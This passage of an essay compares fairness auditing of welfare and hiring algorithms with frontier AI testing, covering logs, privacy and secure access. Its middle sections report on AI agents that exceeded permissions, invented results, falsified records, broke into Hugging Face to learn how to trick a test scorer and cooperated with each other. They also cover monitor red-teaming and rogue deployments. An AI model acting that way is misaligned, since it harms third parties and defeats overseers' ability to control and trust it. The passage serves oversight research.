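The journalists did not get the labels showing which people in the training data had broken the rules. They could see that the model gave women higher scores than men, but not whether women broke the rules more often or the model was wrong about them more often. According to Rotterdam's evaluations, the model was 50 per cent better than picking people at random, but the journalists had no such figure for separate groups.

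Labels from the training data alone would not have answered the question anyway, because the city had chosen many of the people in the data after anonymous tips or in campaigns aimed at a particular group, such as all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. About half of the people in the data were labelled as having committed some breach, compared with 21 per cent of a random sample that the city had investigated. That sample would have avoided the selective labels problem, but the journalists could not tell which rows belonged to it.

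Changing one characteristic at a time can create profiles that are rare in real life, such as a 65-year-old with a small child. The model's training data included few such cases, so its scores for them are weak evidence of how it scores real recipients. Lighthouse repeated its tests on artificial data and got mostly similar results, but neither dataset matched the city's welfare population.

### Reducing bias inside a language model

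The journalists could change the sex column in Rotterdam's model, but a language model that reads job applications has no such column and may infer a person's sex or race from a name or a university. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, looked for bias based on such inferences in commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and several models with public weights.

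Earlier studies had suggested that telling a model not to discriminate was enough to stop it. Karvonen and Marks found that these instructions failed once the prompt resembled a real hiring task, with a company's name, a description of its culture and a requirement to accept only the best 10 per cent of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 per cent between groups. Wherever a bias appeared, it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, and the models' chains of thought showed no sign of it.

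None of these findings required access to the models' internals, only more realistic prompts. Karvonen and Marks used the internals to reduce the bias, in the models whose weights were public. They compared the activations for inputs that signalled one group with those for the other, which gave them a direction $u$ in the space of activations along which the groups differed. While the model ran, they replaced its position along that direction with a neutral value. In simplified form:

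$h' = h - (h \cdot u)u + cu$

Here $h$ is the original activation, $u$ has length one, and $c$ is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along $u$. If one group averages 3 and the other averages 1, every applicant's value along $u$ is set to 2. The rest of the activation stays the same.

The difference in interview rates fell below 2.5 per cent in every case and usually below 1 per cent, with little loss in the models' general performance. Karvonen and Marks had found the directions using simple artificial examples, but the edit also worked on the realistic prompts. Because changing the pattern changed the decisions, the models must have been using it.

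An employer could use this method to stop a tool from reacting to names, but the employer still wouldn't know whether the tool treats its own applicants fairly. Suppose the tool marks down applicants with employment gaps, and more women than men have such gaps. Two applications that differ only in the name would get the same result, but the tool could still select a smaller share of the women. The employer would need its impact ratios to find that out.

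### Amsterdam's model before and after launch

Amsterdam set out to avoid a system like Rotterdam's. Its model was meant to pick out welfare applications worth investigating, so that the city could investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of those cases. It used 15 inputs, none of which was sex, nationality or ethnic background, and a type of algorithm whose workings people can read. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

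The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The resulting records allowed Lighthouse Reports to compare several measures of fairness. For the first version of the model they came out as follows:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
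| Share of all applicants whom the model wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate whom the model flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures, but harder on Dutch applicants by the last, because a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. With the model file and a list of applicants, an auditor could calculate only the first row, the kind of comparison Lighthouse had been limited to in Rotterdam. The other rows also depend on what the experts found.

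Amsterdam decided to equalise the second measure, to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly. It retrained the model after changing the weights of the training cases. Among cases that deserved investigation, it gave less weight to applicants with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. It did the opposite for cases that did not deserve investigation. In the first version, applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as Western applicants to be wrongly flagged. After retraining, the two rates were almost the same. But the gap between full-time parents and other applicants widened, which the city had not intended.

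The city then used the retrained model on every incoming application from June to August 2023. Women were now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones, which reversed the original bias. The model also led to more investigations, which found problems barely more often than the old process had. In late November the city announced it would shelve the pilot. Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025) presents the outcome as a test of whether such a system can ever be fair.

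Amsterdam had access that few outside auditors get. It owned the model, the code and the training data, had chosen a readable design, and had tested the model on recent applications. It still did not foresee how the model would behave in live use, and none of the possible explanations could have been found by inspecting the model's weights. Lighthouse thinks the city set the threshold too low, which would explain the excess flags but not the reversed bias. The applicants may have changed since the test period, or the investigators may have judged cases differently, because the city admitted that its label for "investigation-worthy" was open to interpretation. Chance may also have contributed, as there were only three months of data.

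Lighthouse depended on the city for this finding. European data protection law prevented Amsterdam from sharing the applicants' records, so the city ran Lighthouse's tests itself and returned totals for eight demographic comparisons. Lighthouse saw no sign of altered numbers but could not rule them out, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

### Logs as evidence about a catastrophe that has not happened

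Frontier testers can't wait for outcomes as Amsterdam did. Those who worry that AI agents could escape a developer's control can't use records of past use to estimate how often this would end in catastrophe, because no such catastrophe has happened. But they face a version of Amsterdam's problem, because a model may behave differently in a test and in use. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, object that tests for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals a model's developers did not intend, demonstrate behaviour that may never occur in real settings. They want evidence from actual incidents instead.

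Logs also cover far more activity than a tester can generate. Suppose an agent seriously exceeds its instructions once in 100,000 tasks. A tester who completes 30,000 runs has about a 26 per cent chance of seeing this at least once. A developer whose staff give such agents a million tasks would have about ten cases in its logs, but somebody would still have to find them. An automated monitor that caught all ten but also wrongly flagged one harmless task in 1,000 would produce about 1,010 alarms, 99 per cent of them false.

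METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, is the largest attempt so far to combine tests with information about how companies use AI internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. The companies also shared non-public information about the models' abilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the technology was progressing. METR assessed the risk of a "rogue deployment", a group of AI agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission.

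METR asked whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start rogue deployments. Tests of ability bear mainly on means. Evidence that agents have acted against instructions without anyone trying to provoke them bears on motive, and information about monitoring bears on opportunity. METR concluded that agents inside the four companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but could not have made them hard to shut down. Without information about how the companies used and monitored their agents, METR could have tested the models but would have had to guess whether they had the opportunity.

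#### The 44 incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, the list that accompanies the report, contains 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Some agents exceeded their permissions, invented results or tried to hide what they had done. In 25 cases an agent both overstepped its task and did something deceptive, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection.

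Companies privately disclosed only two of the 44 cases to METR. METR found 18 in its own tests, 21 in documents that Anthropic publishes about its models and three in an OpenAI blog post. METR believes most of the 24 public cases occurred in real use. None of those 24 came from Google or Meta, which may mean only that Anthropic and OpenAI publish more about misbehaviour. New York's hiring audits posed the same difficulty, since an employer might have published nothing because it had nothing to publish.

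The list also can't show how often agents misbehave, because nobody outside knows how many tasks the agents carried out. And if an agent had successfully erased the evidence, the case would probably not be on anyone's list. This makes it less reassuring that, as METR observes, no agent in the 44 cases took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

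METR has tried to find out how much monitors miss by attacking them. According to METR's summaries, one of its employees spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems, and two people, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, later spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities. Auditors can learn something from such tests about the incidents missing from a company's records.

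The terms of the *Frontier Risk Report* limited what METR could tell the public. Companies could not veto the report, but they could redact their own non-public information. They could also leave silently any time before approving its use, so a company with alarming records could have withdrawn without readers learning why. METR stands by its conclusions, but says it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to them, and that its need for good working relationships influenced such decisions.

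### Investigating the Hugging Face incident

On 28 July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, METR published a list of what outsiders would need to investigate such an incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises it. Investigators would try to establish what the agents did and why, whether they deceived people or cooperated with each other, and whether they would have done worse in other circumstances. Investigators would also look for the behaviour's origin in the model's training and ask whether the developer's planned fix would address it.

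The investigation that followed met some of these requests. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they could see at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

| What METR asked for in July | What the investigators had |
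|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents. They could not run the internal model behind the other 95%. |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents worked | About 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, most with small parts missing, and 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had created |
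| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed scope, which excluded how the behaviour arose in training |
| For deeper work, retraining a model without parts of its data to see what changes | Outside the agreed scope for the same reason |

METR had estimated that a full investigation could take weeks or months. OpenAI initially planned for METR's researchers to spend two days at its offices, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI requested, and the researchers focused on the period from 7 to 13 July. They could not query the main model because OpenAI had taken it out of use after the incident, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not query it either.

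The extra days mattered because OpenAI changed the data it supplied. For the first two visits, it supplied about 285 transcripts it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. That selection helps reconstruct the attack, but it would tend to leave out agents that knew of the attack and stayed away. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board, whether or not they joined the attack. The researchers estimated that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 took part in the attack.

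To check whether the set was complete, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity. A harms auditor could similarly take a random sample of rejected applicants and check whether the employer's spreadsheet includes them.

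The transcripts also changed the account of the agents' motives. Early reports said that the agents broke in to steal the answers to a test. After reading the chains of thought, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. Hugging Face had counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, but a record of actions doesn't show which of these aims the agents had.

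In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had falsified small parts of the record of their actions, apparently as experiments. The researchers found no large-scale falsification but could not exclude it. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the researchers could not read everything themselves and had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the analysis, using roughly $400,000 of computing that OpenAI provided. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The researchers caught it making errors and adopting the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

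#### From what happened to why

The biggest gap in the investigation was why the agents behaved as they did. Wijk and colleagues could see from the transcripts that impossible tasks in the test had pushed many agents to look for ways to cheat. One OpenAI researcher suggested that training the agents to collaborate might explain why they followed each other's requests, but the investigators could not check this because the investigation's scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training.

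Investigators of ordinary consumer harm face the same division, as an example from Dehghantanha and Homayoun shows. A financial firm's AI assistant begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. The firm can reconstruct from its logs which instructions and documents the assistant received, and it may find that someone planted a false document. If the cause is corrupted training data, only the model's developer can confirm it. A regulator who sees only the assistant's outputs can establish that it gave bad advice, but will be much less certain why.

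METR's requests have since grown. According to Mother Jones, METR wrote in October 2026 that independent researchers would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have. OpenAI's later agreement with METR was narrower than METR's proposal.

### Logs of actions and records of people

Both communities now ask for records from real use, but they would want different information in them. A frontier tester needs the agent's instructions, its chain of thought, each action it took, the time and the exact model version. These logs may contain no information about the people affected. A harms auditor needs a row for each person, with the person's group, the decision and what happened afterwards, but this table may leave out how the system reached its decisions.

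The two communities also analyse the records differently. One transcript can prove that an agent broke into a system it had no permission to enter, but one rejected application rarely proves discrimination, because the rejection nearly always has another possible explanation. A pattern appears only across many people, and even a complete set of transcripts might not reveal it. In Karvonen and Marks's experiments, the models' reasoning contained no sign of the bias, which became visible only when the researchers compared interview rates between groups.

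Frontier testers may also need records from the people affected. OpenAI did not discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until at least a week after the agents first misbehaved, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. But testers and investigators want these records mainly to learn what an agent did and why, and they have no particular reason to sort the victims by race or sex.

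Suppose a city gave an AI agent the job that Amsterdam gave its model. The agent's logs would show which files it opened, and might show that it had read bank records without permission. They would not show whether it wrongly flagged more women than men, because the findings of each investigation and the sex of each applicant would be in the welfare department's records. The department's records would not show that the agent had opened the bank files. To find out whether the agent's misuse of bank records had led to mistaken investigations of one group more than others, an auditor would need both the logs and the department's records, linked by case number.

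## Where do the two sets of demands conflict, and can secure access settle it?

An auditor who linked an AI agent's logs to a welfare department's records would hold both private information about claimants and confidential information about how a model works. Each community of auditors usually asks for only one of these. Some conflicts between their demands come from this difference, and others come from competition for the same staff, money and testing time. A few conflicts are on record in court filings or published complaints. The rest are inferences from what the two communities say they want, because nobody has documented one community getting its way at the other's expense.

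### Users' secrets and developers' secrets

Sharing logs and tables of decisions exposes the people recorded in them, while sharing weights puts the developer at risk, since anyone who copies them has the product and can train away its refusals. Charnock and colleagues add that a tester who can fine-tune a model and examine its filters learns which harmful abilities the model has and where the filters fail. If the tester's notes leaked, they would help an attacker. Charnock and colleagues also see a risk to the company's reputation if worrying behaviour became public. A harms auditor would be unlikely to accept that as a reason to withhold anything, since exposing such behaviour is a main purpose of an audit.

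The risks of sharing weights and logs are documented, but the conflict between the two sets of demands is an inference. A developer can grant access to both, with a separate safeguard for each. It can keep the weights on its servers and let the auditor run analyses there, and whoever holds personal records can keep them and release only totals. Neither safeguard can replace the other. For example, an interface that protects the weights doesn't protect the privacy of users whose chats the auditor can read through it.

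A developer can decide how much risk to its weights it will accept and sign a contract on those terms, but the people whose information is in the logs are not party to that contract, and most will never hear of it.

### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

Auditors who study outcomes need companies to keep records until somebody asks for them, while privacy rules favour deletion. University of Vermont lecturer Ryan Kriger states the privacy principle in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, saying that a company should not keep data longer than it needs it. The best-documented conflict between these demands is a copyright case.

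The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other news organisations followed. According to *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026), the case depends on whether chatbots compete unfairly with the publishers whose articles helped to build them. That depends partly on how often ChatGPT repeats those articles to its users, so the plaintiffs wanted records of actual use, as a harms auditor would.

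In May 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had chosen to delete. OpenAI objected on those users' behalf. It no longer had to keep new conversations indefinitely as of 26 September 2025, according to its *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), although the Times still wanted it to keep some data from April to September.

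The parties also fought over how many conversations OpenAI should hand over. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) puts the original demand at 1.4 billion. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that by July 2025 the plaintiffs were asking for 120 million, and OpenAI offered 20 million with personal information removed. OpenAI had drawn these at random from conversations dated December 2022 to November 2024. In October it proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. The two sides dispute whether they had already agreed that OpenAI would hand over the whole sample.

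Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million logs, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026. *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) summarises the reasoning. Conversations that don't reproduce any article still matter because they can show whether ChatGPT's answers replace the plaintiffs' work. Stein called users' privacy interests sincere but thought three things protected them well enough: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a court order limiting who may see the material. He also noted that users had given OpenAI their conversations voluntarily, unlike people whose phones the police tap.

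The judges' point about unrelated conversations also applies to a hiring tool. If an employer handed over only the files of applicants who had complained, the auditor could not calculate a selection rate and would have to trust the employer's search for those files.

#### Scrubbing the logs

*Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* criticises the ruling, says the targeted search is much more protective of privacy, and doubts that anonymisation can keep the chats private. Anonymisation failed in a similar case in 2006, when the internet company AOL released about 20 million search queries from some 650,000 users, with a number in place of each name. Reporters at the New York Times identified one user from her searches, even though people reveal far less about themselves in a search box than they do to a chatbot.

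Thorough scrubbing causes a different problem, because it can remove the evidence being sought. In December 2025 OpenAI delivered the sample with more than 19 billion redactions, which the judge estimated at over a thousand per conversation. She called this "frankly mindboggling" and told the company to redo the work with fewer redactions, according to MLex's *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs 'mindboggling,' US judge says*. MediaPost reports that the plaintiffs complained OpenAI had even blacked out the web addresses of their own articles. Those addresses were part of the evidence they were looking for.

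A harms auditor could lose evidence the same way. If an employer removes names from stored job applications, it also removes information that may have influenced a biased model. The employer could instead replace each name with a code for the sex and ethnic group that a reader would probably infer from it. The auditor could then compare decisions about applicants without seeing their names, though a rare combination of jobs and schools might still identify some of them.

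#### Missing conversations

In July 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to punish OpenAI for its handling of the logs. Their motion (News Plaintiffs, 2026) alleges that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the suit began. It also alleges that OpenAI replaced more than a million conversations in the sample because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. The plaintiffs claim that these substitutions left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had looked up news articles online. They further allege that OpenAI already held 78 million de-identified conversations while it was telling the court how hard its logs were to search. OpenAI answered that those conversations came from the same pool as the sample.

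OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" in a statement quoted in *Newspaper groups seek 'serious sanctions' against OpenAI* by Crane-Newman, whose newspaper, the New York Daily News, is one of the plaintiffs. In August the company told the court that it had not violated the preservation order or misrepresented its ability to search (Moreno 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). As of 2 November, the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on the main copyright question (Rijo 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). OpenAI's running account of the case, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, lists no decision on sanctions.

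Whoever is right, deletion can bias a sample even when nobody intends it to. Suppose a chatbot misbehaves in 1 of every 1,000 conversations that users keep and in 1 of every 100 that they delete, perhaps because people delete the embarrassing ones. If users delete a tenth of all conversations, the true rate is

$0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.0019$

An auditor who saw only the surviving logs would estimate about half of that.

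An obvious compromise is to keep a random sample under tight control and delete the rest, but it would suit only one of the two communities. Take a system that handles a million cases and keeps 1 per cent of the logs. With 5,000 people from each of two groups and selection rates of 30 and 21 per cent, a harms auditor could estimate the gap to within about 1.7 percentage points. Now suppose an AI agent seriously exceeded its instructions in ten of the million cases. The chance that the sample includes even one of the ten is

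$1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 0.10$

A frontier tester would want the company to keep every log, or at least every log that a monitor had flagged. The case against OpenAI documents the conflict between retention and privacy, but the further conflict over which logs to keep is an inference from what each community is trying to find.

### Objections to keeping group labels

Calculating selection rates by group requires group labels, but an employer could also use a list of applicants' race, religion or health to discriminate. EU data protection law treats these, but not sex, as special categories of data and prohibits their use unless an exception applies. The EU's AI Act of 2024 created a narrow exception that lets the provider of a high-risk system use such data to detect and correct bias if no other data would do. The provider must delete the labels once it has corrected the bias. Deletion protects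 the applicants, but it also prevents a later auditor from repeating the calculation or checking whether the correction lasted.

Inferring people's race from surnames and addresses avoids asking them for it. But it also assigns a race to people who may have deliberately withheld it, and stores a guess that may be wrong. Someone who objects to being classified has more reason to object to this than to an optional question on a form.

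One remedy is to keep counts and delete the individual records. With two sexes, seven racial and ethnic groups and two possible decisions, 28 numbers are enough to calculate every impact ratio that New York City's hiring law requires. But an auditor can't use them to test a different cut-off or to check whether equally qualified applicants from different groups fared differently. Another remedy is for an independent body to hold the labels and match them to the employer's decisions only for an audit. The employer then never has the labels, but the independent body becomes a target for thieves and governments.

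Privacy objections are documented and have already blocked access to data. Amsterdam refused to give journalists its welfare applicants' records because of European privacy law. That dispute doesn't involve frontier testers, who seldom need to know anyone's race or sex, but a rule written for them could make matters worse. If it required developers to keep a record of every action an agent takes and remove all personal data, it would satisfy a frontier tester but leave a harms auditor with no groups to compare.

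### A few vetted auditors or many independent ones

Brundage and colleagues propose giving accredited auditors deep access to a company's confidential information. Part of the audit team would see some of the most sensitive material on site, under a restrictive non-disclosure agreement. Boards, executives and sometimes regulators would get the full report, and everyone else would get a summary or a redacted version. Harms auditors, however, include journalists and academics whose job is to publish. Companies did not choose ProPublica or Lighthouse Reports to examine their systems, and probably would not have.

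Simple arithmetic supports both positions. Suppose each organisation that holds a copy of a model's weights has a 1 per cent chance of leaking them in a given year. With five such organisations, the chance of a leak is about 5 per cent. With 100, it is 63 per cent. But suppose also that each auditor has a 10 per cent chance of noticing a particular fault. Five auditors would together have a 41 per cent chance of finding it, and 50 would have a 99.5 per cent chance. (Both calculations assume that the organisations succeed or fail independently, which is generous, since auditors trained in the same methods tend to miss the same things.)

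Confidentiality terms can restrict publication, as they do in the copyright case. According to OpenAI, only the plaintiffs' outside lawyers and hired consultants may see the ChatGPT logs, so reporters at the newspapers that won access can't read them. Even the share of all conversations that OpenAI reported deleting is blacked out in the public version of the sanctions motion.

Both positions are documented, but a direct conflict between them is inferred, and it is partly avoidable. A few vetted teams could work with the weights while anyone could test the public product. Public testing needs legal protection because companies have threatened and subpoenaed outside researchers. Brundage and colleagues recommend "safe harbors" for good-faith research and auditing, provided auditors follow established practice. A journalist might still object that someone has to decide what counts as established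 practice.

### Filters on or filters off

Frontier testers ask for unfiltered endpoints because, as Charnock and colleagues write, the guardrails on a released product can obscure what the model can do. Harms auditors want to test the system people use, including its filters, because the filters are sometimes at fault. Suppose a chatbot's filter wrongly blocks 2 per cent of harmless questions in standard English and 6 per cent of the same questions in another dialect. An auditor with only the unfiltered model would miss this difference, while one with only the product would find it but might not know what caused it, because, as Casper and colleagues observe, black-box access doesn't let auditors study a system's filters separately.

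Wang and colleagues compared chatbots with the matching APIs and documented differences between them. The conflict between the two requests is again inferred, and the remedy is simple. The developer can supply both versions, and the auditor can report which one produced each result. But testing two versions takes longer than testing one, and the reported testing periods before release have often lasted about a week. A tester who has eight days and needs to investigate biological weapons risks is unlikely to spend four of them on dialects. A harms auditor can at least return to the product after its release, when the filters, users and deployers' own settings are in place.

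### Money, staff and attention

Some harms-focused researchers argue that concern about catastrophic risk crowds out the problems they study. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argued that the overwhelming focus on whether AI could help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons had obscured AI's present use in military surveillance and targeting. Their complaint is about attention, not auditors' access, but the same reasoning would apply to a legislature with time for only one AI bill.

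In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This openly excluded the harms auditors' questions from the work of a well-funded testing body. The money might not otherwise have gone to their work, though, and Britain has separate regulators for discrimination and data protection.

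The best evidence against the crowding-out argument comes from public opinion. In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in total. Reading headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more throughout. But people can worry about both at once, while regulators have fixed budgets and parliaments have fixed timetables. The experiments therefore don't test the most important version of the argument, which is that work on catastrophic risks takes money and time away from immediate harms.

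Charnock and colleagues warn that developers, too, may not have the staff time and experience to spare for the safeguards that deeper access requires. They suggest a dedicated liaison for auditors and standard terms, so that nobody has to negotiate each audit from scratch. A liaison would help both communities, and so would standard terms if they covered both. The summary of Brundage and colleagues' proposal groups risks into misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and emergent social effects such as addiction. Discrimination could fall under unintended behaviour, but it isn't among their examples, and an auditor could cover them all without calculating a selection rate.

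### Running analyses without copying the weights

Most technical remedies let an auditor learn from material without taking a copy. For weights, the usual method is de facto white-box access, in which the developer's computers run the auditor's programs and return only the results.

The results themselves can leak secrets. Charnock and colleagues note that log-probabilities can reveal the size of a model's internal layers. A developer can limit such leaks by capping how much data the interface releases. If a model's weights take up a terabyte and the cap is a gigabyte a day, copying them through the interface would take at least 1,000 days.

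The cap also slows honest work. Suppose a tester wants to train a probe for sandbagging. If one layer produces 10,000 numbers per token, at two bytes each, the activations for 100,000 tokens come to two gigabytes and would take two days to download. The tester could instead send the training program to the servers and download only the finished probe, which would contain about 10,000 numbers, or 20 kilobytes. An interface that accepts the tester's programs is therefore both safer and more useful than one that exports raw activations, as long as the developer lets the tester write those programs freely.

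Charnock and colleagues list further precautions from other industries: accounts that expire automatically, a record of every file an auditor opens, and a rule that each auditor sees only what the task requires. Most of these would protect chat logs as well as weights. They think such measures can probably handle the risks, but they base this on experience in other industries, not on a trial with frontier models.

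#### Rooms and contracts

Some material is too sensitive for any remote connection, so auditors examine it at the company's site. The company provides a room and a computer, screens the auditors, and may escort them. Charnock and colleagues describe such arrangements as routine in other industries.

The news organisations' experience shows how much secure access depends on who controls the room and equipment. To search OpenAI's training data, their lawyers and experts had to travel to a single room in San Francisco and work on laptops that OpenAI supplied. They reported nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, and said that OpenAI refused to install some of their software and shut down searches in progress. In November 2024 they told the court that OpenAI engineers had erased their programs and search results from one machine. OpenAI replies that the Times had asked for a change to the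 machine's setup, which wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive the Times was wrongly using for storage. It says the Times only needed to run its searches again.

An invited auditor would probably have an easier time than opposing parties in a lawsuit, who have little reason to be patient with each other. But even by the company's account, the visitors lost work because they did not control the computer. An agreement could set the hours, software and computing power in advance and let the auditor's own engineer administer the machine. If a neutral body ran the room, neither side would have to rely on the other's engineers.

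Contracts address the remaining risks through penalties for leaks and rules about publication. They can deter an auditor from leaking, but they can't undo a leak once someone has posted model weights or private medical details online.

### Questions put to data that the auditor never sees

For personal records, the simplest arrangement is the one Amsterdam used, in which the data holder runs the auditor's tests and returns only totals. The auditor then has to trust the data holder, though several techniques can reduce the need for trust.

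In secure multi-party computation, several parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their data. Suppose two employers want to know how many applicants from group B they selected in total, and neither wants to reveal its own figure. The first selected 84. It picks a random number, say 6,291, sends that to one server, and sends 84 − 6,291 = −6,207 to another. The second employer selected 40, and sends 2,118 to the first server and −2,078 to the second. The numbers each server receives reveal nothing about either employer's figure. The first server's total is 8,409 and the second's is −8,285, which add up to 124.

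Boston University researchers built a system on this principle for the Boston Women's Workforce Council, which uses it to measure pay gaps across local employers without seeing any one company's payroll. The system can help a city measure the size of a problem, but it can't help a rejected applicant find out which employer discriminated, because the method is designed to hide that information. The servers also can't verify that an employer entered its true figures.

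A secure enclave is a protected area of a processor that runs a program on data nobody outside can read, and certifies which program ran. A developer could load its model's weights and a tester could load secret test questions. The tester would get the scores without seeing the weights, and the developer couldn't train its next model to pass the questions because it wouldn't learn them. For outcome data, an employer could load its records and an auditor could load the code that counts them. Charnock and colleagues note that all the parties still have to be online at the same time.

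Zero-knowledge proofs replace trust in hardware with mathematics. The developer first publishes a commitment $c$, a short string that fixes the weights $w$ without revealing them. When the model $f$ turns an input $x$ into an output $y$, the developer also supplies a proof that it knows some $w$ for which

$\text{Com}(w) = c \quad \text{and} \quad f_w(x) = y$

Anyone can check the proof without learning $w$. If a vendor attached a proof to every hiring decision, an auditor could confirm that the model it tested also assessed the applicants, and so detect a vendor that showed auditors a fairer model. But the proof covers only the calculation, so a vendor could still run the real model on invented applicants and produce valid proofs of the results. Proofs for a large model also take a lot of computing to produce. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues thought that enclaves and proofs would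 have to become more efficient before anyone could rely on them at scale.

### How much noise a count can bear

Totals can also give people away. If a report says that an employer rejected eight applicants over 60 with a disability, and next week's report says nine, anyone who knows who applied in between knows what happened to that person. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to each published figure. Formally, a method $M$ is differentially private with parameter $\varepsilon$ if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one person and any set of results $S$,

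$P(M(D) \in S) \leq e^{\varepsilon} \cdot P(M(D') \in S)$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 1.105, so including a particular person in the data can make any result at most about 10.5 per cent more likely. The published figures therefore reveal almost nothing about that person.

Adding or removing one person changes a count by at most one. The standard method adds noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls away evenly on both sides, with scale $1/\varepsilon$. Its standard deviation is

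$\frac{\sqrt{2}}{\varepsilon} = \frac{1.414}{0.1} \approx 14$

The noise is the same size whether the true count is 300 or 8. The table shows its effect on the two groups from the earlier hiring example and on a small third group, assuming that the number of applicants is public and that group A's exact rate of 30 per cent is known. The published figure would fall within the ranges shown about three times in four.

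| Group | Selected / applicants | True rate | Rate after noise | True impact ratio | Impact ratio after noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 / 1,000 | 30% | 28.6% to 31.4% | 1 | – |
| B | 84 / 400 | 21% | 17.5% to 24.5% | 0.70 | 0.58 to 0.82 |
| C | 8 / 40 | 20% | below zero to 55% | 0.67 | below zero to 1.83 |

The noise barely affects the figure for group A. It makes the figure for group C useless, with a 22 per cent chance that the published number of selected people would be negative. Even group B, with 84 people selected, could fall on either side of the four-fifths threshold. The noise does the most damage to figures for small groups, such as older women from one ethnic minority, and discrimination often affects such groups.

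Choosing $\varepsilon = 1$ would cut the standard deviation to 1.4, small enough that group C's count could still be useful. But one person's presence in the data could then make a result up to 2.7 times as likely, which is a much weaker privacy guarantee. No formula gives the right value of $\varepsilon$, because somebody has to decide how much privacy to give up for an accurate audit.

Each further question also reduces privacy. If an auditor could ask for the same count 100 times and average the answers, the standard deviation of the noise would fall from 14 to 1.4. The data holder therefore sets a total privacy budget and divides it among the questions. New York's hiring audits report results by sex, by race and by both together, so each applicant appears in three sets of counts. If the data holder splits a total $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 equally among the three sets, the standard deviation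 of the noise in each count rises to about 42, half of the 84 people selected from group B.

An auditor bound by confidentiality could see the exact counts in a secure room and add noise only to the published version. That solves the problem for the auditor, but readers would have to trust what the auditor says about group C.

Differential privacy poses a more basic problem for frontier testers, who have to read the transcripts themselves because they may be looking for a single one in which an agent escaped its restrictions. The technique guarantees that no single record changes the result much, so if each transcript counts as one record, the guarantee that protects a user also hides the incident.

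### Clio and summaries of use

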